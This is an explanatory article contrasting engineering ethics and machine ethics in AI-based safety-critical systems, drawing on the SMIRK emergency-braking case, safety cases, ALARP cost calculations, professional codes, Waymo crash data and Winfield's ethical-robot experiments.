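# Engineering Ethics and Machine Ethics in AI-Based Safety-Critical Systems

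## Two kinds of ethics in a safety-critical AI system

Engineering ethics and machine ethics both apply to AI systems that can injure or kill people. Engineering ethics concerns the duties of the people and organisations that design, test, certify and operate such a system. Machine ethics is the attempt to make the system's own decisions take moral considerations into account, and the study of that attempt.

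Suppose an automated car is travelling along a country road at 72 kilometres an hour when someone steps onto the road 80 metres ahead. The car will cover that distance in four seconds. Engineering ethics concerns what the car's makers owed this pedestrian, mostly in work done before the car was sold: choosing the cameras, gathering the pictures from which the software learned what a person looks like, deciding how often it could miss one, and judging the car fit for sale. Machine ethics concerns what the car should do now, and whether moral considerations should enter into how it selects an action. It could brake as hard as possible, brake gently, or steer around the pedestrian into the other lane, and these options divide the danger differently between the pedestrian, the passengers and whoever is driving behind.

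### Basic safety terms

A *safety-critical system* is one whose failure or misbehaviour can kill or injure people or do serious damage. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems*, gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. An automated car's steering and braking are also safety-critical, unlike the software that picks its music. According to *Safety Critical*, a reference page from the engineering professional body IEEE, such systems are subject to special requirements for how engineers develop and verify them and what evidence engineers must produce before deployment.

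Knight's definition mentions only failure, but with AI "misbehaviour" is worth adding. A camera system can work exactly as built and still mistake a person in a dark coat for part of a hedge. It has not failed in the way a burst brake line has, but the person is in just as much danger. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) explains that the car industry has a separate standard for each case. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that remain when everything works as intended but the intended function is not good enough.

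The same team built SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, so that it could publish everything about the system's safety. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and the team warns that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. It assists a human driver rather than replacing one. When a radar detects an object ahead, ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network examines the part of the camera image where the radar found the object and estimates whether it is a person. A further check rejects images that look like nothing in the training data. If the system identifies a pedestrian, the braking module always applies full braking power.

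The neural network is a *learned component*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. An engineer can check the time-to-collision calculation, which is not learned, line by line, but can tell far less from reading the network's numerical weights, so the team specified what the network had to achieve. It had to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy, miss no more than 7% of them within 50 metres, and raise at most one false alarm per thousand images. Because the camera supplies ten images a second, missing a pedestrian in one image may not matter much. The team therefore also required that, in 99% of runs of five images, the network miss a pedestrian in no more than one image.

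A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm. OPSS, the British government's product safety office, defines the word more widely as "a potential source of harm", which also covers substances and buildings. Borg and colleagues identified two kinds of hazard for SMIRK. It might miss a pedestrian, or it might mistake a traffic cone or an animal for one and brake, which they call ghost braking. A hazard does not always lead to an accident. Ghost braking hurts nobody on an empty road, but it can kill if a lorry is close behind.

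Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A scratched bumper every week may well be a smaller risk than one death every ten years. Borg and colleagues rated the severity of a missed pedestrian as very high and that of ghost braking as high. They also judged that the driver could still brake if the system missed a pedestrian, but would have no chance to step in during ghost braking. In a driverless car, nobody is there to brake when the network misses a pedestrian, so the same error in the same software carries a greater risk.

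Reducing one of the two hazards also tends to increase the other. A network tuned to flag more doubtful shapes as people will generally miss fewer pedestrians but brake more often when nobody is there. Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each miss avoided, and that decision shifts danger between people in front of the car and people behind it. Borg and colleagues report, as one of their main lessons, that the formula they used to pick the final network encoded essential trade-offs, so the whole team needed to agree on it. In choosing the formula, the engineers made a morally significant decision before the system braked for anyone.

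A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the learned component of SMIRK, the evidence and argument comprise 34 items, including the requirements, the training data and the test results. SMIRK's makers argued for its safety on simulated country roads, so their argument does not support using it in a city at night. A safety case also depends on what counts as acceptably safe. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, set out how to build a safety case for an entire autonomous system, but they take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leave the legal and ethical considerations behind it to separate guidance. A team can follow their method faithfully and still need to explain to the public how much danger is too much.

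*Certification* is a formal decision by an authority or independent body that a system meets set requirements. For vehicles, it is usually called type approval. In the European Union, Regulation 2018/858 sets the type-approval requirements for all new vehicles (European Commission, 2025). On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must demonstrate that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as taking a safety-case approach. Roughly, this means that the manufacturer argues that its system is safe and the authority decides whether the argument is good enough.

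*Design time* is the period when people decide how a system will behave, and *run time* is the period when it acts in the world. SMIRK's makers set the 93% target at design time, and the four seconds before a collision are run time. For the pedestrian on the country road, engineering ethics belongs mostly to design time and machine ethics to run time. This division does not hold in general, because the makers' duties continue after the sale. The UN regulation requires them to monitor how their vehicles perform on real roads and to report it.

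Machine ethics usually begins at design time. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), for example, people first write social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules in a formal notation, and software then uses those rules to steer the system away from unacceptable behaviour while it operates. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) objects to relying on predefined rules and proposes that the system itself work out trade-offs between values that change over time. People still have to build that ability into the system beforehand.

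### Where the two fields belong

Discussions of robots and ethics confused these matters even before companies sold rides in driverless cars. In *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?*, first published in 2006, Asaro pointed out that "ethics in robotics" could mean at least three things: the ethical systems built into robots, the ethics of the people who design and use robots, and the ethics of how people treat robots. Applied to the car, these become the moral considerations, if any, that shape its choice between braking and swerving; the conduct of the company that built it and of the person who sent it out; and whether anyone could wrong the car itself. The third plays no part in what follows, because it does not affect the pedestrian's safety.

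Asaro uses "engineering ethics" for the practical problem of how best to design a robot that is safe and cannot easily be misused or cause unintended consequences. Automated driving is one of his examples. A driving system needs far better sensors and processors than a robot vacuum cleaner, but he calls it "morally simplistic" because nobody should get hurt if the designers do their work well and the system acts as designed. On his view, the designers take over the responsibility that a human driver used to carry. Asaro wanted researchers to study the three senses together. He saw a robot as one part of a larger system of people and machines, and wanted a framework that could distribute responsibility across all of it. Such a framework would still require knowing which part of the larger system a given complaint is about.

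*Machine Ethics*, the introduction by Winfield, Michael and colleagues to a 2019 journal issue on the subject, makes a simpler division of robot and AI ethics into two branches. The much larger branch concerns how human developers, manufacturers and operators should behave to minimise the harm from robots and AI through poor design, inappropriate application or misuse. The smaller branch, machine ethics, concerns how robots and AI systems can themselves behave ethically. Philosophers in that branch ask whether a machine could be ethical at all and which ethics it should follow, and engineers try to build one. The branch was very small at the time, and Winfield and colleagues knew of only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. They counted as machine ethics both machines designed only to avoid bad outcomes and machines that reason about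 ethics, a distinction they took from the philosopher James Moor.

Writers don't all use the term "machine ethics" in the same way. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as ethics for machines as subjects, rather than for the human use of machines as objects, which fits the division well enough. But the same work says that writers often leave unclear whether machine ethics is part of AI ethics or all of it, and questions whether the term has one consistent meaning. Winfield and colleagues treat machine ethics as the minor part of AI ethics.

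Engineering ethics is only part of the larger branch. Winfield and colleagues mention AI systems that recommend loans, determine welfare payments or recommend prison sentences. Whether a government should let software determine welfare payments is a question about human conduct, so it belongs to the larger branch. But it is a question for legislators and voters, and engineering expertise cannot settle it. Engineering ethics covers what people owe the public because of their professional role: the engineer who signs a test report, the company that releases the product, the authority that approves it and the operator that runs it. *Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) lists responsibility, due diligence and commitment to public safety among its core principles. For the team behind our car, due diligence might mean testing the pedestrian detector at dusk and reporting a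 bad result even if that delays the launch.

### Why a system can do well on one count and badly on the other

Engineering ethics assesses what people did, and machine ethics assesses how a machine selects its actions. The two assessments need not agree.

Suppose the makers of a self-driving car consulted widely and gave it a considerate rule, to slow down early whenever someone on foot is near the road, even if the passengers arrive late. But they were behind schedule and skipped the tests at dusk. One evening the detector misses a pedestrian, so the car never applies the rule and hits the pedestrian at full speed. The rule was sound, but the makers failed in their duty by skipping the tests. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes representing a norm in a machine from technically preventing the machine from violating it. A car's software may contain the prohibition on running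 a red light, but if the mechanism that enforces it breaks down, that is a technical failure and not necessarily an ethical decision by the car.

The opposite case can arise with another of Asaro's examples, a robot that dispenses medicine in a hospital. Suppose the robot never confuses two drugs, and its makers tested it thoroughly and were honest about its limits. It serves patients in the order in which they ask, as the hospital requested. During an epidemic, a drug runs low, and the robot gives the last dose to someone who could have waited a week while another patient urgently needs it. Every part worked, but the robot allocated the dose badly because the way it selected its actions did not account for need.

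It is sometimes fair to criticize a team for not having thought of epidemics, because people choose the rules and a bad rule often reflects badly on whoever chose it. But Asaro also observes that reasonable people often disagree about how to distribute medical goods fairly. A team that consulted the hospital, followed an accepted policy and documented its choice may have met every professional duty and still built a machine whose allocations many people would think wrong.

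The two counts are not fully independent, and the dependence runs mostly in one direction. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish "understanding", such as detecting an object, from "deciding", such as selecting whether to slow down or change course. In one of their examples, a car enters a roundabout with a cyclist approaching from the right. The car may have failed to detect the cyclist, or detected the cyclist and entered anyway. Their method treats both as the same hazardous scenario, because what the car's software registered is only a possible cause. That is sensible if the aim is to keep cyclists alive. But to judge whether the car chose badly, we need to know what its software had registered, because a rule about giving way to cyclists can affect the outcome only if the software has registered one.

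Winfield and colleagues make a similar point about robots meant to protect people. Such a robot has to recognize when a human is at risk and identify the kind of risk, which is hard even in a controlled environment. A frail elderly person is in more danger than a fit one, and the presence of a nurse changes the situation again. A care robot's moral rules may well require it to treat these cases differently, but its sensors and software must first be able to tell them apart, which is an ordinary engineering problem.

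## Engineering ethics: what designers and certifiers owe the public

The codes of conduct published by engineers' professional bodies are the plainest record of what engineers believe they owe the public. Three apply to our automated car. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States is for engineers of every kind. The Association for Computing Machinery's code (ACM, 2018) is for people who work with computers. The Engineering Council's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026), written with the Royal Academy of Engineering, covers the profession in the United Kingdom.

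### The duties in the codes

All three codes put public safety first, though no longer in the same words. Members of NSPE must "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". They must also act for their employers as faithful agents, but the duty to the public takes precedence if an employer wants to sell a car that isn't ready. In 2017 Britain's Engineering Council also told engineers to hold the health and safety of others paramount, but since February 2026 it has asked them to make it "a leading priority", which leaves room for competing priorities. The new introduction still puts people's safety at the forefront, so the Council may not have meant to weaken the duty, but an engineer arguing against a launch date now has weaker wording to cite.

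Engineers also owe the public competence. The NSPE code forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects they are not competent in. One engineer may take responsibility for a whole project, but only if qualified people sign for each technical part. A brake expert who signs off the training data for a pedestrian detector has broken the code, even if the data are sound. Under the ACM code, someone who discovers partway through a job that they lack the expertise must tell the employer, who can then allow time to learn, find someone else or drop the work.

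The duty of honesty includes disclosure as well as not lying. NSPE requires reports to include all relevant information and treats omitting a material fact as a way of deceiving the public. ACM calls for full disclosure of a system's limitations to the appropriate parties. The 2026 British principles add a duty to communicate uncertainty and the limits of the evidence, which may be most of what engineers can report about a learned component.

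Engineers must also report dangers. If someone overrules an NSPE member's judgement in a way that endangers life, the member must notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. The ACM warns that careless reporting can itself do harm, so its members should investigate a risk properly before reporting it.

These duties fall on individuals. NSPE explains in a note that its code covers professional services, which real persons must perform, and that working inside a corporation does not excuse anyone. Law, contracts and technical standards bind the company that sells the car, which has signed no such code. Much of safety engineering consists of routines that a company can adopt so that public safety does not depend on the conscience of whoever is on duty.

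### From duties to practices

These codes don't help an engineer with design decisions such as where to put a radar. For those, a team starts with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone. In a fault tree analysis, engineers start with a bad outcome, such as the car failing to brake for a pedestrian, and work backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they take a part, such as the camera, and trace the effects of each way it could fail. Both methods turn the duty to protect the public into work that a manager can schedule and an outsider can inspect.

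Independent review helps catch gaps in the designers' competence. People are bad at noticing what they don't know, so the detector needs a reviewer who did not design it and whose bonus does not depend on the launch. ACM asks for professional review at every stage of the work.

A safety case makes honesty easier to check. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its usual structure as claims, arguments and evidence. For our car, one claim might be that the detector misses no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The evidence is a set of test results, and the argument is the reason for thinking that the test pictures resemble what the car will meet on the road. If the argument is weak, even excellent test results can fail to support the claim.

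Certifiers have duties too. Engineers who belong to NSPE may approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards, and the competence rule covers approval as well as design. A certifier who approves a safety case without understanding how the network was tested fails the public in much the same way as an engineer who skips the test.

Incident reporting gives people a routine way to fulfil their duty to speak up. If a test driver has to take over because the car did not slow for a child, someone must investigate the driver's report even though nobody was hurt. Without this routine, the driver would have to decide whether the event was worth making trouble over.

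### ALARP

The makers could always buy a better camera or test for another year, but at some point they have to stop. Under British safety law, they can stop when the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This principle goes back to Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The mine owner could decline a precaution only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

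*ALARP "at a glance"*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for its own staff, explains how ALARP differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Ordinarily, a company adopts a measure if the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure even if the costs exceed the benefits, unless it can show that the costs are grossly disproportionate.

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 driverless taxis and could fit each with an extra sensor for seeing people in the dark. The sensors would cost £0.9 million in total over ten years, and would cut the yearly risk of a death by 2 in 100,000 for each taxi. The expected number of deaths prevented is

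2/100,000 × 1,000 taxis × 10 years = 0.2.

If the firm values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £0.4 million. The sensors would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because they cost £0.9 million, more than twice the benefit. Under ALARP, the firm first multiplies the benefit by a *disproportion factor*, which is how many times the benefit the cost can be before it counts as grossly disproportionate. With a factor of 3, the limit is £1.2 million, so the firm has to fit the sensors.

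The result depends heavily on the factor, and HSE has no formula for choosing it. Its nuclear inspectors start from a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. If the taxi firm argued that its cars pose only a low risk to the public, a factor of 2 would bring the limit down to £0.8 million, and the sensors would seem too expensive. With a factor of 10, the limit would be £4 million. So the engineers who choose the factor are making a moral judgement about how much extra the firm should spend on other people's safety.

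Still, the firm could not reject the sensors just by choosing a factor of 2. According to HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, the inputs can be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and a cost that exceeds the limit by less than the uncertainty is not a compelling reason to leave a measure out. Here the cost exceeds the limit by only an eighth. The firm would also have to subtract any savings from the cost. If the sensors prevented £0.2 million of repair bills, their net cost would fall to £0.7 million, which is below the limit even with a factor of 2.

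The same checklist gives the example of a much larger accident, an explosion at a chemical plant that could kill 20 people and injure 340. Engineers put its probability at 1 in 100,000 a year over a plant life of 25 years. The expected benefit of eliminating it is about £9,300, using HSE's 2003 value of £1.34 million for preventing a death. Even with a factor of 10, the company might have to spend only about £93,000. The sum is small for an accident that could kill 20 people because the explosion will almost certainly never happen.

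HSE does not let a company use this calculation to excuse evidently poor engineering, to justify an intolerable risk, or to avoid established good practice unless the alternative is at least as effective. In most workplaces, good practice determines what is required, so nobody needs to calculate. Driverless taxis are too new to have much established good practice, so their makers must rely more on calculation, with less reliable numbers. Older industries have difficulty too. ORR, which regulates Britain's railways, found that the rail industry was inconsistent in how it tests what is reasonably practicable. The calculation also adds up deaths without distinguishing who died, so it cannot show whether passengers gain safety at the expense of pedestrians.

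ALARP is a British principle for workplaces, and carmakers more often speak of avoiding "unreasonable risk". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that the standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk by reference to society's moral concepts. An engineer who consults the standard to find out how much risk is acceptable must therefore still answer a moral question.

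### What learned components change

The taxi firm's calculation started from a cut in risk of 2 in 100,000. Engineers can often get such a number for a steel bolt or a relay from long experience with identical parts, but it is much harder to get one for a neural network.

Nobody can write a complete specification for an AI model that detects pedestrians. ISO/PAS 8800, the standard for AI in road vehicles, defines an AI model as something that produces predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Engineers use machine learning because they cannot list every arrangement of pixels that shows a person. They can specify the accuracy they want, as the SMIRK team did, but nobody can tell from an accuracy target which 7% of pedestrians the network will miss. Nolte and colleagues add that a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output, so success on one picture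 is weak evidence that the network will succeed on a nearly identical one.

Nolte and colleagues, two of whom work for vehicle makers, nevertheless think that engineers blame AI for too much. Much of the difficulty comes from the open world, because designers cannot foresee everything a car will meet, even if they write all its software by hand. A person pushing a wardrobe across a dual carriageway is a problem with or without AI. Engineers who follow ISO 21448 classify driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then search for unknown hazardous ones. Their view seems right, and it implies that a maker who failed to study the roads where its cars would drive cannot morally excuse itself by saying that neural networks are hard to understand.

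A second change is that the quality of the evidence depends on the data. Suppose the makers test the detector on 10,000 pictures of pedestrians within 50 metres. It misses 6% of the 9,800 pedestrians in daylight and 40% of the 200 at dusk. The total is 668 misses, or 6.7%, which meets the 7% target. A report giving only the total would be accurate but would conceal the danger at dusk. The NSPE rule about material facts requires the engineer to report the dusk result separately. This takes competence as well as honesty, because someone must first think to sort the pictures by time of day.

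A result like this also doesn't directly measure the risk to people on the road, since a miss in one picture need not lead to a collision. Nolte and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 treats the safety requirements for the whole vehicle as already settled and gives no specific method for connecting them to the network's performance. Makers have to work out that connection themselves, and the taxi firm's figure of 2 in 100,000 would depend on it.

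Updates can also invalidate a safety case. A safety case for a bridge can stay valid for decades if the bridge and its traffic stay the same, but retraining a network can change all its weights at once. A detector that has improved at dusk may have become slightly worse at detecting cyclists at noon, and the old test results apply only to the previous network. Lee and colleagues note that developers who build on another company's language model may not even know when it changes. A carmaker that trains its own detector is better placed because it can hold back an update until testing is complete, if it is willing to wait.

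ACM holds that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Nolte and colleagues likewise want makers to monitor their vehicles in the field and, in severe cases, to take the whole fleet off the road until they have fixed the fault. A company that cannot do this probably should not release a learned component that can kill someone, however good the test results.

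### How much driving is enough

Road deaths are easier to interpret than laboratory evidence, but they are so rare that a fleet would have to drive a long way before counting them could show how safe the cars are. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far.

Suppose deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of driving n miles without any is e^(−rn). To reject a rate of r with 95% confidence, n must be large enough to make this probability 5%, which gives

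n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

If a fleet has driven n miles without a death, its death rate per mile is, with 95% confidence, below about 3/n. American drivers at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet needed about 275 million miles without a death to show that it did better. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The test takes longer where human drivers are safer. Britain had 4.7 road deaths per billion vehicle miles in 2024, according to the government's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report*, so a fleet would need nearly 640 million miles without a death to show that it beat that rate.

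If one death occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the American target rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

In 2016 these distances made road testing look hopeless. Since then, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven nearly as far as the first of them. It has analysed more than 270 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June 2026, and reports 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 crashes, which implies about 185 crashes where the human benchmark predicts about 1,025. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured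 cyclists.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but other evidence supports it. Quartz (2026) reports that the company's research has passed peer review and that federal authorities receive its crash data. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison over roughly 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Waymo's own figure is 82%, but it counts only crashes with a reported injury, so both figures can be right.

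The benefit also varied by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception to the favourable results. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, was sceptical of the whole comparison, arguing that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

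These results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the cities where Waymo operates. Injuries are common enough that comparing their rates doesn't require billions of miles of driving. The evidence about deaths is weaker. Waymo combines fatal crashes with those causing serious injury, and the figure of 1.09 deaths covers all American roads, whereas Quartz notes that the taxis keep to urban roads mapped in advance. The 270 million miles were also driven by a series of software versions, and the newest has driven only some of them.

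An honest engineer would state these limits alongside the result. Waymo (2026) did so in part in its June update, which compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period and counted crashes regardless of fault. But people often leave out the limits when they repeat a figure. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) omits the five cities. A rival company that cited the same figure to show that driverless cars in general are safe would mislead the public about its own cars, which have different software and may have driven very few miles.

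### Speaking up

The Engineering Council's *Guidance on Whistleblowing*, published in June 2025, states that engineers have an ethical responsibility to act when they come across a material and unmanaged risk to others. An engineer who stays silent can lose professional registration. In most cases, the guidance advises raising the matter with a manager first, then through the company's reporting system, and then with a regulator. British law does not require that order, and it protects workers who reasonably believe they are acting in the public interest. It also voids any contract clause meant to silence them. The guidance warns that other countries may offer little protection, and that posting on social media is a poor way to raise a concern.

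The codes also impose a duty of confidentiality, which can conflict with the duty to the public. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communication with METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

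Both sides could find support in the codes. NSPE bars engineers from revealing an employer's information without consent, except where the law or the code authorises it. ACM allows disclosure to appropriate authorities if the information is evidence that someone has broken the law or the code. Whether the researchers did their duty depends on what they told METR and what they had permission to tell, which the two sides dispute. The effect on their colleagues is easier to judge. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Engineering Council asks engineers to foster a culture in which people can raise concerns without fear of reprisal. Even a dismissal that a company considers justified can damage that culture if the remaining staff cannot tell what conduct was prohibited.

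### Whether codes change what people do

These documents may not change anyone's behaviour. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the ACM code in 2018, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios, each requiring an ethical decision, and told only some participants to consider the code. They found no evidence that the code affected the participants' decisions.

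This result is discouraging but narrow. The participants answered questions about imaginary jobs, with no manager pressing them and nothing to lose. Reading a code once is also different from belonging to a profession for twenty years. A code may work mainly by giving engineers something to cite in an argument, or by giving a professional body grounds to expel someone, and a questionnaire would not detect either effect. However, developers do not need to belong to the ACM to write braking software, so the threat of expulsion won't affect everyone.

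The experiment is evidence against relying on a code of ethics alone. The practices described above are more likely to work because they depend less on what people remember under pressure. For example, a developer who has never read a code of ethics will still test the detector at dusk if an independent reviewer refuses to sign off without the results.

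## Machine ethics: moral rules in the system's own decisions

An automated car must still choose what to do when someone steps onto the road, no matter how carefully its makers have worked. Researchers in machine ethics try to bring moral considerations into that choice. Most of their systems run only in a laboratory or a simulator, but they are simple enough to follow step by step, and some of their failures are instructive.

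### Moor's four kinds of agent

In 2006 the philosopher James Moor divided machines into four kinds by the role ethics plays in what they do, and writers on machine ethics still use his division. He explained it again for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions can harm or benefit people, whether or not anyone intended the effect. A factory robot arm that repeats the same swing all day is an example because it can crush a worker who walks into its path.

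An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Moor's examples include devices that warn pilots when they are near the ground or on a collision course. SMIRK, the simulated emergency braking system, is also an implicit ethical agent. Its makers decided at design time that it should brake fully for pedestrians, and nothing in its software represents a moral reason for doing so.

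An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and uses them to choose what to do. An example is an unmanned aircraft whose software, in an emergency, compares the available plans by the moral principles each would break.

A *full ethical agent* also makes moral judgements and can justify them, and it has consciousness, intentionality and free will. An airline captain who lands on a river rather than risk gliding over a city is an example. No machine is a full ethical agent, and Moor thought research could progress without settling whether one ever will be.

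Writers disagree about where implicit agents end and explicit ones begin. The roboticist Alan Winfield helped to build a robot with a fixed rule for protecting people from harm. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he concedes that the robot cannot choose its rule or justify its decisions, but he counts it as explicit because it predicts the consequences of its actions and applies an ethical rule to them. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) requires only that moral premises appear directly in the machine's programming or reasoning, so the robot would also qualify under that definition. With one rule for one kind of danger, it falls well short of Moor's standard, which requires explicit agents to handle a variety of situations and find reasonable resolutions when principles conflict. In 2009, Moor thought that a sophisticated explicit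 agent was still science fiction.

Tolmeijer and colleagues think the dispute arises partly from Moor's categories, because he never defined an agent, and people can reasonably doubt whether even an autopilot is one. The dispute matters in practice because Winfield and colleagues want stricter oversight for explicit agents. A carmaker that wanted to avoid that oversight would have a reason to call its car implicit. A regulator could instead ask whether the software contains a moral rule or ranking that someone could read and change, and if it does, someone outside the company should probably read it.

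### Rules from principles and rules from cases

Allen, Smit and Wallach distinguished in 2005 between top-down and bottom-up ways of building an ethical machine. In a top-down method, as Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, people choose a set of ethical rules, perhaps from a moral theory, and write a decision procedure around them. In a bottom-up method, the machine learns to tell right from wrong without anyone giving it a theory, typically from examples. A hybrid machine starts with rules or values and modifies them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, use "hybrid" a little differently, for a system that learns some of the quantities a theory needs, such as how bad each outcome is, and then applies the theory top-down. (Winfield and colleagues use "top-down" and "bottom-up" the other way round.)

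For our car, a top-down programmer might write a rule that the car must never increase the danger to a pedestrian to save time. A bottom-up programmer would collect hundreds of traffic situations, ask people what the car should have done in each, and let software find the pattern in their answers. A hybrid approach might keep the written rule but have the car learn from cases how close a pass counts as dangerous.

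A top-down rule is easier to check before anyone uses the machine, but moral principles are abstract. "Do no harm" does not specify which sensor readings indicate harm. Charisi and colleagues think that written rules work best in limited domains where designers can predict the situations. A machine that learns from cases does not need the principle stated in advance, but what it learns depends on the cases. Winfield and colleagues warn that the data may be biased, and that a principle learned in one setting may not work in another.

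### A robot that predicts before it acts

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a top-down system. They began with a thought experiment in which a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground. For each of the robot's four possible actions, its software predicts what will happen to both and scores the danger to each from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a slow collision.

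| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the robot minimised only its own danger, it would stand still or turn left, and the human would fall. Under the rule that Winfield, Blum and Liu gave it, the robot takes the action with the lowest danger score for the human, unless the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, in which case it takes an action that is safe for itself. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the human, which is worse for the robot than standing still but much better for the human than falling into the hole.

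The rule resembles the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which says that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The robot's designers did not claim that an ethicist would call it ethical. Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, a philosopher who read their paper, thought they could claim that the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, consequences, but not that it chooses the right action all things considered. Others object that such robots are merely safer.

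The team then tested the idea on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Robot A had the rule. Robot H stood in for the human and could avoid obstacles but not detect the hole. Every half second, a simulator predicted the next ten seconds for both robots under each of about 30 actions that A could take. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, which limited it to 300 simulated seconds, or 30 ten-second runs, in each half second.

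With 30 actions, the team could no longer assign scores by hand, so it used a formula. One term raised the scores of actions that brought A closer to its destination. A stronger term, which applied only when H was in danger, raised the scores of actions that brought A closer to H. By choosing numbers that made the second term stronger, the team made the moral decision that rescuing H matters more than reaching the destination, which few people would dispute.

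When A was alone, it avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and moved into H's path, which triggered H's collision avoidance and made H turn aside. A rescued H in every run.

The team then added another stand-in for a human, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. In a blog post of the same title (2014), Winfield gives the results of 33 runs. A rescued one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in 14. These counts match the percentages in the paper, which reports that A rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

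A had enough time to rescue one of the two robots, but its software recalculated everything each half second and kept no memory of the previous result. A would start towards one robot, then turn back when the next calculation favoured the other, and keep switching until it was too late to rescue either. Winfield calls this dithering. When A had only H to protect, frequent recalculation helped because it corrected errors in predicting where H would go. Many of the successful rescues with two robots depended on small chance differences in position or timing that put one robot in danger slightly sooner.

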